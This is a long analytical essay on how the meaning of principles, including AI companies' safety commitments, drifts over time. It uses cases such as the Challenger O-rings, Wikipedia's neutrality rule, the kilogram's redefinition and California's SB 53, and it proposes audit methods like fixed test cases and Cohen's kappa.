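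Anthropic's usage policy of October 2026 contains an exception for government customers. Earlier versions let the company sign contracts that adapted its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers, if it judged the remaining safeguards adequate. This is reasonable for an agency that studies enemy malware, because the ordinary rules might forbid that work. But it means that readers can't learn from the public policy what a government may do with Claude. They would need to see the contract, and the public would probably not have learned the details of this one without the lawsuit.

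### Renaming the safety institutes

Governments can also change what a principle means by changing the body that puts it into practice. Britain and the United States both announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

| | Stated tasks in 2023 | Stated tasks after the change |
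|---|---|---|
| Britain | Test advanced models, carry out safety research and share information; concerns include weapons, loss of control and effects on society such as bias | Concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse; no focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| United States | Develop standards for safety, security and testing; find ways to authenticate AI-generated content; provide places to test for risks | Work with industry on voluntary standards; test for cyber, biological and chemical risks; assess foreign models; resist "burdensome" foreign regulation |

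Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said when he announced the new name that the institute's work would not change. Its publications mostly support this, though work on bias was the main stated loss. In 2024 it tested models for hacking ability, knowledge of chemistry and biology, and weak safeguards. In 2025 it continued these tests, started a fund for alignment research, and published experiments on political persuasion with about 77,000 people. Persuasion is more a social effect than a weapons or crime problem, so the new name describes the institute's work less well than the old one did.

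The American change went further. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name, he said people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Months earlier, *Wired* had reported that the institute's outside partners received new instructions that left out "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and called for work on reducing "ideological bias". In 2024 the institute had drafted guidance for developers on preventing misuse and tested new American models before release. The renamed centre still tests American models, but its most prominent publication of 2025 was a critical evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Part of that evaluation measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese government's political narratives, which is legitimate to measure but is also a test of political content.

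This kind of change can alter what a company's promise means even if the company does nothing. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models. They could keep a promise to cooperate with the government's testers for years while a different administration decides which risks those testers look for. A drafter who wants to avoid this should specify which tests the promise covers, as well as who runs them.

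### What the pledges that held had in common

Three of the five pledges in these cases held up reasonably well. American nuclear operators kept to their industry's standards, many signatories followed Sullivan's workplace rules, and Anthropic had not given up its two limits by late November 2026. Google abandoned its refusals, and Responsible Care's members did not cut pollution faster than other companies.

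Outside enforcement may explain the two older successes. A regulator could close a nuclear plant, and investors could use a published rating to decide whose shares to sell. The chemical association had neither kind of check in the 1990s. At Google, the employees who had put pressure on the company over Maven lost much of their influence.

Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern, because the most powerful outsider punished it for keeping its promise. It had other customers, and its limits were narrow enough that giving in would have been obvious. Good corporate character alone doesn't explain why it kept the promise, since in the same month the same leaders dropped the company's commitment to pause development. Backing down from a refusal that the Secretary of War has publicly challenged is probably more embarrassing than revising a long policy document.

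Five cases are too few to support much of this. They are well known because something dramatic happened, and a pledge that a company quietly keeps for thirty years rarely makes the news. The verdicts also depend on when they are made. Google's pledge lasted more than six years and would have counted as a success in 2023, while Anthropic's limits had faced less than a year of open pressure.

There are also too many possible explanations for so few cases. Suppose someone checks ten features that have nothing to do with success, such as whether the founder was religious, and each is as likely to be present as absent in each case. A single feature has a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly separating the three successes from the two failures, in either direction. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − (15/16)<sup>10</sup>, or about 48%.

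The payoff table strengthens the argument for outside enforcement by giving a reason to expect enforcement to work. Before publishing a pledge, a drafter can apply the same reasoning by estimating what the developer would lose by keeping it for a year while competitors did not, and asking who would penalize the developer for breaking it.

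## Noticing that the meaning has changed

People can loosen a principle a great deal without noticing, because they usually compare each decision with the previous one rather than the first. Suppose the company that promised "we will not deploy unsafe models" starts by accepting at most 100 dangerous answers in 10,000 test requests. A new model gives 110, and the release committee approves it because the difference is small. The committee then treats 110 as the limit, allows the next model 121, and keeps raising the limit by 10%. After seven such increases, the limit is about 195 (100 × 1.1<sup>7</sup>), although nobody on the committee ever voted to raise it by more than 10% at a time.

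A ban on any model more than 15% worse than the last one would not have helped, because the committee would still have approved all seven. If it had measured the 15% from the original limit, it would have refused the second loosening, which brings the total increase to 21%. New members make the problem worse, since someone who joins after the fourth loosening will think of 146 as normal.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

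On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. NASA had known for years that gas was eroding the rings.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996; new edition 2015), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how the agency came to accept the damage. She had expected to find misconduct, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She found that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules. When they discovered damage, they acknowledged it as a possible danger, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. They judged the next damaged ring against what they had accepted the last time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

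NASA's repairs seemed to work. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers added a heat-resistant putty and the shuttle kept coming back. When gas got past the first ring, the second one held. NASA therefore waived its own requirement for the rings and kept flying rather than stopping to redesign the joint (Retro Report, *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*).

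Vaughan explains in a later chapter, *System Effects*, why the warnings caused so little alarm. A flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one, so engineers thought they had solved the problem. Some of the worst damage happened in conditions so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. And once damage was common, its regularity suggested that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA's system for tracking problems drew attention only to those "outside the data base". Each problem that NASA accepted enlarged the database, so similar problems no longer stood out.

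The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, objected to one of the calculations behind these decisions. Gas had burned a third of the way through a ring's radius, and in tests a ring had failed only when cut through the whole radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the engineers had not designed the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant something was wrong.

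The shuttle's record of 24 launches without a disaster was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If every launch had carried a 5% risk, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 29% (0.95<sup>24</sup>).

NASA's Flight Readiness Review was a serious process with four levels. It was open to everyone and encouraged specialists to attack one another's reasoning. But the upper levels relied on the project groups for their analysis, so a judgement that the rings were safe to fly passed upwards and became the starting point for the next review. This did not depend on concealment, since people throughout the agency knew about the damage. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally.

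Gradual loosening was only part of the cause of the accident. NASA also needed to keep to its schedule to secure funding from Congress. It stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to study an ambiguous problem at length. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stiffen the rings, but they did not have enough data to persuade the managers. Because NASA had already accepted so much damage, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

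In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth after a piece of foam had struck its wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. Days after the accident the programme manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." The official investigation concluded that NASA had repeated the pattern Vaughan described. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) reports that Vaughan worked for the investigators and largely wrote the relevant chapter of their report, so their conclusion is weaker corroboration than it looks.

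Experience can be a good reason to loosen a limit. NASA's engineers knew the O-rings were eroding but not why. They could have defended a new limit for erosion if they had understood its cause and shown that it could not get worse. A committee that loosens a limit should be able to explain why the new one is safe without relying on the lack of failures so far.

### Why people widen a category when its cases become rare

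People can also tighten a standard without noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked them whether each dot was blue. After the first 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue". Students who saw a constant mixture did not change their judgments.

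In further experiments, participants still widened the category of blue when the researchers told them that blue dots would definitely become rarer, asked them to be consistent, and even paid some of them for consistency. The same thing happened when participants had to pick out threatening faces.

One of the experiments resembled the work of a release committee. Participants acted as a board deciding whether scientists could carry out studies on people. They read 240 invented proposals, which other people had rated from very ethical to very unethical. After 96 proposals, the researchers showed some participants fewer unethical ones. Those participants then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start.

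A release committee could do the same. If the company's safeguards make plainly dangerous models rare, the committee may start calling borderline models unsafe and conclude that the company has made no progress. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work on social problems may miss their own successes for this reason.

When the researchers made blue dots *more* common, the opposite happened: participants called fewer of the borderline dots blue. A safety team that sees more alarming behaviour every month might stop worrying about the milder cases, which is close to what happened with the O-rings. A standard may therefore become stricter as a problem becomes rarer and looser as it becomes more common, though the researchers tested the loosening only with dots.

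Later work limits how far the finding applies. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that people who search a scene for a particular object usually miss it more often when it is rare. An engineer searching thousands of logs for one sign of sabotage may miss it, while a colleague who judges proposals one at a time sees too many problems. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) cites studies in which the widening seems to occur when people judge women's body size but not men's. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a very small neural network on a changing mixture of items, and it erred in the opposite direction, recognizing all the items in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one. Modern language models are far more complex, but a company that uses one to judge its cases shouldn't assume that it will make the same mistakes as people.

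### How Wikipedia's neutrality rule changed

These experiments cover a few hundred decisions by people working alone. Wikipedia's archives preserve nearly all of the decisions its editors have made over two decades of arguing with one another. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) describes the Neutral Point of View rule as one of the encyclopedia's five foundational pillars. Under the rule's 2020 wording, editors must represent the significant views published by reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias".

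In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson studied how editors of the English edition came to read the rule differently. He chose 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, and examined their opening sections at the end of each year from 2001 to 2020. He placed each version in one of five categories. The examples below describe an invented remedy.

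| Category | How an article might begin |
|---|---|
| Fringe normalization | Moon water relieves headaches. |
| Teach the controversy | Supporters say that moon water relieves headaches, and critics say that it does not. |
| False balance | Some medical organizations say that trials found no effect, but practitioners dispute the trials. |
| Identification of the fringe view | The scientific consensus is that moon water has no effect, though practitioners disagree. |
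| Proactive fringe-busting | Moon water is a pseudoscientific remedy with no effect on headaches. |

The articles moved down this list over time, and none moved up. Early editors of the homeopathy article reported what advocates and critics said and discouraged taking sides. By 2020, its first line described homeopathy as pseudoscientific.

Steinsson then read the archived arguments to find out why. He sorted the editors into an "anti-fringe" camp, which wanted strong sources and plain statements of fact, and a "pro-fringe" camp, which wanted a wider range of sources and attribution for every contested claim. The pro-fringe camp lost most of the early disputes. Wikipedia's elected arbitrators decided cases on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006. Although they formally judged conduct, most of the editors they punished were pro-fringe. Between 2005 and 2008, volunteers also wrote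 supplementary guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medicine, which helped the anti-fringe camp in later arguments.

Some of the losing editors kept fighting until administrators banned them, some left or wrote less, and others adopted the new reading. To check whether this was happening outside his 63 articles, Steinsson sampled contested votes and looked up what the voters did afterwards. The pro-fringe voters had left at a higher rate, and many of them had been among the most active editors.

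Departures like these can reverse a decision even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 editors want to ban a newspaper as a source and 40 do not. Decisions on Wikipedia usually need about two-thirds of the votes, so the proposal fails. If 20 of the opponents later give up and leave, the same 60 supporters make up 75% of the voters and the proposal passes. In 2017 editors voted to stop using the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, as a source for statements of fact, after earlier discussions of such bans had ended without one. Steinsson argues that the editors who would have blocked the ban had left by then. The community banned 38 more sources in the next four years.

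He rejects several other explanations. The political shocks of 2016 came too late to explain the change, since the articles had already been changing for years. Attitudes in society changed, but individual editors in both camps kept voting much as before. New editors could have brought new ideas, but experienced ones had the advantage in disputes and taught newcomers the accepted reading. Nor does he think Wikipedia just followed its sources, because the sources did not all move in one direction. The Croatian edition started with the same core rules, but its volunteers gave credence to pseudohistory and anti-gay rhetoric, which is good evidence that the wording of the rules didn't determine the outcome.

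### Improvement or capture

Steinsson thinks the change improved reliability, and so does Ijaz in *How Conflicts and Population Loss Led to the Rise*, a summary for the American Political Science Association. This is hard to dispute for medicine and climate science. Someone who looks up a remedy wants to know whether it works, and an article that gives both sides equal space does not represent the evidence "proportionately".

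Steinsson's definition of the camps makes the role of politics harder to judge. He describes the anti-fringe editors as liberal and the pro-fringe ones as more supportive of conservatism. *Recent research* (2023), a review in Wikipedia's own newspaper, The Signpost, criticized him for giving little justification for this and for not releasing his classification of individual editors. Outsiders therefore can't check how many of those who left were defending homeopathy and how many were defending conservative newspapers. The review also cited 2012 research by Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu, who found that articles on American politics were moving from left to right, mainly because new articles leaned Republican.

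The mechanism does not necessarily produce good results. Steinsson himself suggests that it may have strengthened illiberal governments in Europe, as their opponents emigrated. The interpretation of a rule can become more uniform because the better argument won or because the people who disagreed left.

Critics on the right argue that articles will lean towards whichever side has more approved sources. The Critic, a British magazine that makes this argument, counted 16 right-leaning outlets on the list of banned sources. The count alone doesn't establish bias, because those outlets may have made more errors. A test for bias would compare how editors treat left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar records of accuracy.

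Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Jimmy Wales and drafted its neutrality rule, has long condemned how editors now interpret it. In June 2026 editors banned him indefinitely for calling on outsiders to influence a discussion, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. He had proposed a group to bring more right-leaning perspectives to the site, which is allowed, but he broke the rules by inviting his 91,000 followers on X to join the debate about it. Slashdot's summary of the report adds that editors imposed the ban before the minimum 72-hour discussion period had ended. A long-time editor defended the decision in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually*, but admitted that many less prominent articles fall short on neutrality.

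The ban is weak evidence about whether the current reading of the rule is fair, since Sanger broke a different rule. But it removes another dissenter, and according to Steinsson, removals affect later votes in the same way whether or not they were deserved.

The evidence supports the view that the change was an improvement on scientific subjects, but it doesn't settle whether it was capture on political ones. Steinsson reports that some conservative editors who accepted the new reading began to use it themselves, insisting that Wikipedia state a *New York Times* criticism of a left-leaning politician as fact. If such editors succeed about as often as liberal editors with equally good sources, the reading is probably even-handed.

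### A procedure for checking a principle

The people responsible for an AI principle can prepare for such a dispute when they adopt it. They should save every published version with its date, including definitions, annexes and any official guidance on interpreting it, and give a copy to someone outside the company. When a new version appears, they should compare it with both the first version and the previous one. Willison did something similar with OpenAI's mission by putting each year's wording into a tool that programmers use to track edits. They should check even small changes in wording, since replacing "will" with "aim to" can remove a duty.

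They also need a record of decisions, because a principle's meaning can change while its wording stays the same. Each entry should give the facts, the answer, the reason and the earlier decision that people relied on. The record should include projects that staff thought the principle didn't cover, because a narrowing definition will show up there first. The invented committee would have noticed that it was becoming more lenient if it had seen a column reading 100, 110, 121, 133.

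The most direct check is a set of fixed test cases. When the company adopts the principle, it writes perhaps 50 short cases, most of them borderline, and records a decision and a reason for each. One case might read, "A model gives a chemistry graduate a working nerve-agent recipe in 3 of 1,000 attempts. A rival's model, already on sale, does so in 5. May we release ours?" Every year, a panel from outside the company judges the cases again, using the principle's original text and without seeing the old answers or the company's recent decisions. The people who now interpret the principle judge the same cases separately.

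The experiments by Levari and colleagues suggest keeping the mixture of clear breaches, clear non-breaches and borderline cases the same each year, and showing each panel the cases in a random order. Otherwise a change in the mixture could look like a change in the principle.

The two new sets of answers are most useful together.

| Current interpreters | Outside panel | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
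| Agree with the original answers | Agrees with them | The reading has not moved on these cases |
| Disagree | Agrees | The company's reading has moved |
| Disagree | Disagrees in the same way | Ordinary usage has changed, or the original answers were odd |
| Agree | Disagrees | The company is keeping to a reading that outsiders can't find in the text, and should write it down |

Fixed cases become dated, so the panel should also judge a few new ones based on current technology and say whether the principle still prevents the harm it was meant to prevent.

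### Measuring how far two panels agree

Two careful panels will disagree about some cases even if nothing has changed, and they will agree on some by chance. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, now called Cohen's kappa, that corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two panels judge the same 50 cases, and each finds a breach in 30 of them.

| | Second panel: breach | Second panel: no breach |
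|---|---|---|
| **First panel: breach** | 26 | 4 |
| **First panel: no breach** | 4 | 16 |

The panels agree on 42 of 50 cases, or 0.84. If each had found breaches at random in 60% of cases, they would both have found one in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and both found none in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.52. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

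κ = (0.84 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Whether 0.67 is worrying depends on the baseline. If the company had two independent panels judge the cases in the first year and their kappa was also 0.67, the same figure five years later is no sign of change.

Kappa can't show which way a standard has moved. Suppose the second panel finds only 22 breaches, all of them among the first panel's 30. The panels still agree on 42 cases, and kappa rises slightly to 0.69. But in all eight disagreements, the first panel now finds a breach and the second does not. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all eight going the same way would be 1 in 128. The keepers should therefore count the disagreements in each direction and read the reasons given for them.

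The figure also depends on how common breaches are among the cases. If each panel had found a breach in only five of the 50, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.11. With only 50 cases, a result of 0.67 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.9. Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the panels were right, because they could make the same mistakes.

### Scoring companies on their White House commitments

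Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had published by the end of 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave a point only if the company's own documents contained enough evidence.

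OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The paper's summary gives the average for that commitment as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because with eleven companies on zero and none meeting all three requirements, the average could not exceed 20.8%.

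The scores are based on what companies disclosed, and a company may have protected its weights without describing how. High scores can be misleading too. Companies scored highest, at 92%, on labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them made no models that generate either and got most of those points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

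Vague wording made the scoring harder. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of 480 answers, or 76%, which they call substantial agreement. If each awarded points in about 53% of cases, in line with the final average, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance. Kappa would then be about 0.51, which counts as only moderate agreement on a commonly used scale. The whole team settled the disagreements through discussion, so the published scores partly reflect its own reading of the commitments.

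The scope of the commitments also changed within two months. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September, when eight more companies signed, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's most advanced existing model. Under the July wording, a smaller company could have released new models for years without the commitments covering any of them. Two companies that said they had signed "the White House commitments" could therefore have promised different things.

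A single round of scoring can't show whether companies got better or worse at keeping their promises. Wang and colleagues published their criteria, evidence and search tools, so others can ask the same 30 questions again. The questions need to stay the same for the scores to be comparable. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an older scoreboard that inspired their method, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but some of the fall may have come from new questions and new companies in the 2025 edition.

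### What policy trackers can catch

Anyone can now follow edits to company policies without checking the pages by hand. Open Terms Archive, a public project, records the terms of online services and publishes each change, and the Midas Project has kept a public log of edits to AI companies' safety policies. When a company replaces a text without saying so, the Internet Archive's copies of old web pages can show the earlier version. These services make it harder to delete a commitment unnoticed. They produce many trivial alerts, so a person still has to decide which edits change a duty. They can also miss a new rule if a company publishes it on a page they don't track.

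Tools that track edits can't detect a new reading of an unchanged text. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics read the same table differently, so a tracker would have found no edit.

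## Changing the text while keeping its meaning

When the wording of a principle goes out of date, a company may have to change the wording to keep the meaning. The scientists who maintain units of measurement did this with the kilogram in 2019. They replaced the whole definition but kept the unit the same size, so kitchen scales didn't need adjusting.

### How scientists replaced a metal cylinder

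From 1889, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-alloy cylinder that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept in a vault near Paris. Comparisons with its official copies over the following century showed that the masses had drifted apart by around 50 micrograms, but nobody could tell which had changed. If a scratch had removed metal from the original, its mass would still have been exactly one kilogram by definition, and the measured mass of everything else would have risen slightly.

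Scientists wanted a definition that could not wear out, so they based it on the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in nature that links the energy of light to its frequency. The constant's unit combines the kilogram, the metre and the second, so once the metre and the second have definitions, fixing the constant's number also fixes the kilogram. One way to connect the constant to a real object is a Kibble balance, which holds up a weight with the force from an electric current. Physicists can use the balance to calculate the constant from the weight's mass, or the mass from the constant. Another way is to calculate the number of atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.

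In 2005 five metrologists argued that it was time to switch. But the two methods then disagreed by nearly one part in a million, or about a milligram per kilogram, which was 20 times the drift that had caused concern. So in 2013 the committee responsible for mass required at least three independent experiments, covering both methods, to agree. Each had to have an uncertainty of at most 50 parts per billion, and at least one had to have an uncertainty of at most 20. According to Wikipedia's *2019 redefinition of the SI base units*, a committee found that the agreed conditions were met, and the international conference in charge of units then approved the change unanimously in November 2018.

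To keep the kilogram the same size, the scientists measured the Planck constant in terms of the old kilogram and then declared their best figure exact. Physics World's *New definition of the kilogram comes into force* gives it as 6.62607015 × 10<sup>−34</sup> kg m<sup>2</sup> s<sup>−1</sup>. If they had chosen a number 1% higher, the kilogram would have become about 1% lighter, and someone who weighed 70 kilograms would have weighed 70.7. Their measurements were uncertain by about 10 parts per billion, so the old cylinder still weighed one kilogram to within roughly 10 micrograms. The Chemical Engineer's *New definitions for the kilogram, mole, ampere, and kelvin* could therefore say that the size of the units would not change.

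BIPM's *SI Brochure* (2021) lists the same two independent methods for making a kilogram from the new definition. At first, the laboratories' results did not agree closely enough for each laboratory to rely on its own result, so they temporarily adopted a shared average.

### Why values are harder than masses

The metrologists stated what had to stay constant, and showed that it would, before they switched. An AI company can sometimes do the same. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways around the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system to do this work and compared it with the outsiders on the same eight questions and three generations of filter. The system matched or beat the best outside attempt in all 24 combinations. Anthropic judged the results itself, but if it ever wants to rely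 on the system instead of the outsiders, it has a comparison that others can question.

That comparison was between two methods of testing, and it is much harder to show that a new wording of "we will not deploy unsafe models" means the same as the old one. The old kilogram was a single mass, whereas a principle implies an answer for every case that might come up. Suppose an old and a new wording give the same answer in all 50 of a company's fixed test cases. They could still give different answers in 6% of similar cases, because two wordings that differ that often would match on all 50 by chance about once in 22 tries (0.94<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.045). They might differ far more often in cases unlike those 50.

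The metrologists also agreed on what they were trying to preserve, and none of them stood to gain from a lighter kilogram. A biosecurity specialist and a civil-rights lawyer would not agree on which part of the meaning of "unsafe" to hold constant, and the company that rewrites the word has product launches that the new definition could affect. A company also can't easily find two independent ways to check whether the meaning has changed. The Kibble balance and the silicon sphere depend on different physics, so they were unlikely to share an error, but two panels of judges may share errors because their members went to the same universities.

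A drafter can therefore rarely show that a rewrite preserves the whole meaning of a value, but she can show that it leads to the same answers in named cases and protects against the same named harm, which is a smaller claim that other people can check.

### When a new reading preserves the old meaning

Sometimes people can preserve a text's meaning only by applying it differently. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, calls this translation. The introduction to the American Constitution Society's *It Is a Constitution We Are Expounding* (2009), which reprints part of his 1993 article, explains that a provision may need to be read differently to have the effect it had when it was written. *Translating the Constitution* (Balkin, 2020), a review of Lessig's later book, describes translation as working out what effect the text had in its original setting, then looking for whatever would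 have the same effect today.

Wiretapping is a persuasive example. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, forbids unreasonable searches. At that time, officers who wanted to learn a family's secrets generally had to enter the house. In 1928 the Supreme Court decided that federal agents who had tapped a bootlegger's telephone lines had not searched anything, because they had never entered his property. The Court kept close to the old application of "search", but people were now less protected, because their private conversations travelled along wires in the street. In 1967 the Court changed its position and treated listening in on a call from a phone booth as a search. The new reading protects the same people from the same intrusion, and eavesdropping fits the word "search" fairly well.

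The same method can support a rule that nobody would find in the text. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, but in 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that kept the products of child labour out of interstate trade. Balkin reports that Lessig sees decisions like this one as translations too. On this view, the framers had designed a national government with limited powers. As the economy became national, the power over commerce could have reached almost everything, so judges added limits of their own to preserve that design.

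A judge with the opposite politics could have used this method to uphold the law by describing the framers' design as a single national market. Balkin notes that Lessig's translator preserves purposes stated in fairly broad terms. Lessig counts both the ruling against school segregation and the rulings against limits on working hours as translations. If a method can justify almost any result once the judge chooses a broad enough purpose, it does little to restrain the judge.

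Balkin adds what he calls a publicity problem. Judges tell the public that they are following the text. If they believe they may add to it or ignore it, people are wrong about the rules they live under, and the judges can't correct them without losing authority. He thinks the text is binding until it is formally amended. Interpreters may apply its broad terms to new facts, but each application has to be consistent with the words.

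That distinction works well for an AI company whose staff run powerful models internally long before launch. Engineers already speak of "internal deployment", so a company that has promised not to "deploy" unsafe models can extend the promise to internal use by applying its existing words. But suppose the company argues that the promise exists to make the world safer, that the world is safer if careful companies stay ahead, and that a model which keeps it ahead therefore cannot be "unsafe". It could use this argument to excuse every launch. A company that believes the argument should propose an amendment, so that outsiders can see what it is giving up.

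### How hard a text should be to change

If a text is too easy to change, it binds no one, because people who want to break a rule can rewrite it first. But people who need a different rule will reinterpret the existing one if the text is too hard to change. Americans have amended their Constitution only 27 times and have never altered the words of the Fourth Amendment, so the change in how it applies to wiretapping came entirely from judges. Alabama, by contrast, amended its 1901 constitution more than 900 times, often for a single county.

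Suppose a company's nine directors vote independently on changes to its principle. Each is 90% likely to support a change the company clearly needs and 50% likely to support a doubtful one.

| Votes required | Chance that the needed change passes | Chance that the doubtful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 39% | 0.2% |
| Eight | 77% | 2% |
| Six | 99% | 25% |
| Five | 99.9% | 50% |

Requiring unanimity stops nearly all the doubtful changes, but it also stops about six in ten of the needed ones, which staff may then make quietly by reinterpreting the text. A company could instead require six votes in favor on two occasions, some months apart. The needed change would still almost certainly pass, and the doubtful one would pass between 6% and 25% of the time, depending on how much the directors reconsider between votes.

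Real voters bargain with and influence one another, so the formal rule may matter less than this suggests. The legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and James Melton tested this on national constitutions in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015). Earlier researchers had built several indexes of how hard each constitution is to amend, using features such as the size of the required majority. Ginsburg and Melton found that these indexes agreed poorly with one another and did little to predict how often countries amended their constitutions. A better predictor was how often a country had amended its previous constitution. They took this as a measure of the country's "amendment culture", roughly how normal its people think it is to change the text.

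Their result doesn't prove that the rules are irrelevant. Difficulty is hard to measure, and a noisy measure makes its effect look weaker than it is. A country that often amended its previous constitution may also have had unstable politics. In 1994 the political scientist Donald Lutz found that constitutions with harder amendment procedures were amended less often. Still, a company shouldn't expect a voting threshold to protect its principle if its staff are used to new versions every few months. It also needs a habit of explaining each change, so that frequent revision doesn't become a way to avoid the rule.

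### Guarding the term "open source"

An organisation that maintains a definition can also leave it unchanged and write another one for new technology. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, has maintained the Open Source Definition, a set of ten criteria for software licences, since 1998. For instance, anyone must be able to use the software for any purpose, and the author must supply the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. OSI failed to get a trademark on "open source", so it can't stop anyone from using the words. Its authority comes from its list of approved licences, which many companies and public bodies rely on.

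In 2023 Meta released its Llama 2 models and called them open source. The licence restricted some uses and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected that these terms broke its criteria. But OSI's old definition of open source did not settle what "source" means for an AI model. Developers produce a model's weights by training it on data. A programmer usually prefers the weights for adapting the model to a new task, but needs the training data to find out why the model repeats a slander or to remove what it learned from stolen documents.

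OSI published a separate Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. It does not always require the data itself, partly because some data, such as medical records, cannot lawfully be shared. OSI said it was preserving the freedoms to use, study, modify and share. Critics, including Bruce Perens, the main author of the original definition, thought nobody could fully study or modify a model without its data. Meta also rejected the definition, but because it considered it too strict.

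Both OSI and its critics were trying to translate the old definition, but they disagreed about what had to stay constant. OSI's choice lets more systems qualify, but a reader can no longer assume that "open source" means having everything the original developer had. OSI at least made the choice in public and left the software definition unchanged.

The AI definition has had limited influence. OSI kept version 1.0 through 2025, though two candidates for its board campaigned against it that year. In July 2025 the European Commission set its own conditions for which models count as open source under the EU's AI Act. They exclude licences that limit user numbers, like Meta's, but do not adopt OSI's text. Many developers now call a model "open-weight" if they release only the weights, which protects the meaning of "open source" better than stretching the term would.

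### What happens when an AI company changes its framework

Safety frameworks have stewards too, and since 2025 laws and codes have told them what to do when they change the text.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | Anthropic's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million | Companies that signed its safety chapter | Anthropic |
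| Regular review | At least once a year | At least once a year, and whenever the framework may no longer be adequate | Outside check of procedure about once a year |
| Duties after a change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Record the date, version, changes and reasons; give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days | Publish the new policy by the day it takes effect and log the differences; keep old goals public |
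| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Loss of reputation |

The main duties in SB 53 are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, so a promise that was once voluntary becomes a legal duty for as long as it stays in the framework. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

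The law makes it risky to delete a safeguard secretly or to keep one on paper and ignore it. But a company can weaken its framework as much as it likes if it publishes a justification, which need not be a good one. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". The company has 30 days after the change to publish its justification, so it could loosen a limit on 1 March, launch a model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. An attentive reader might notice earlier, because the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the launch.

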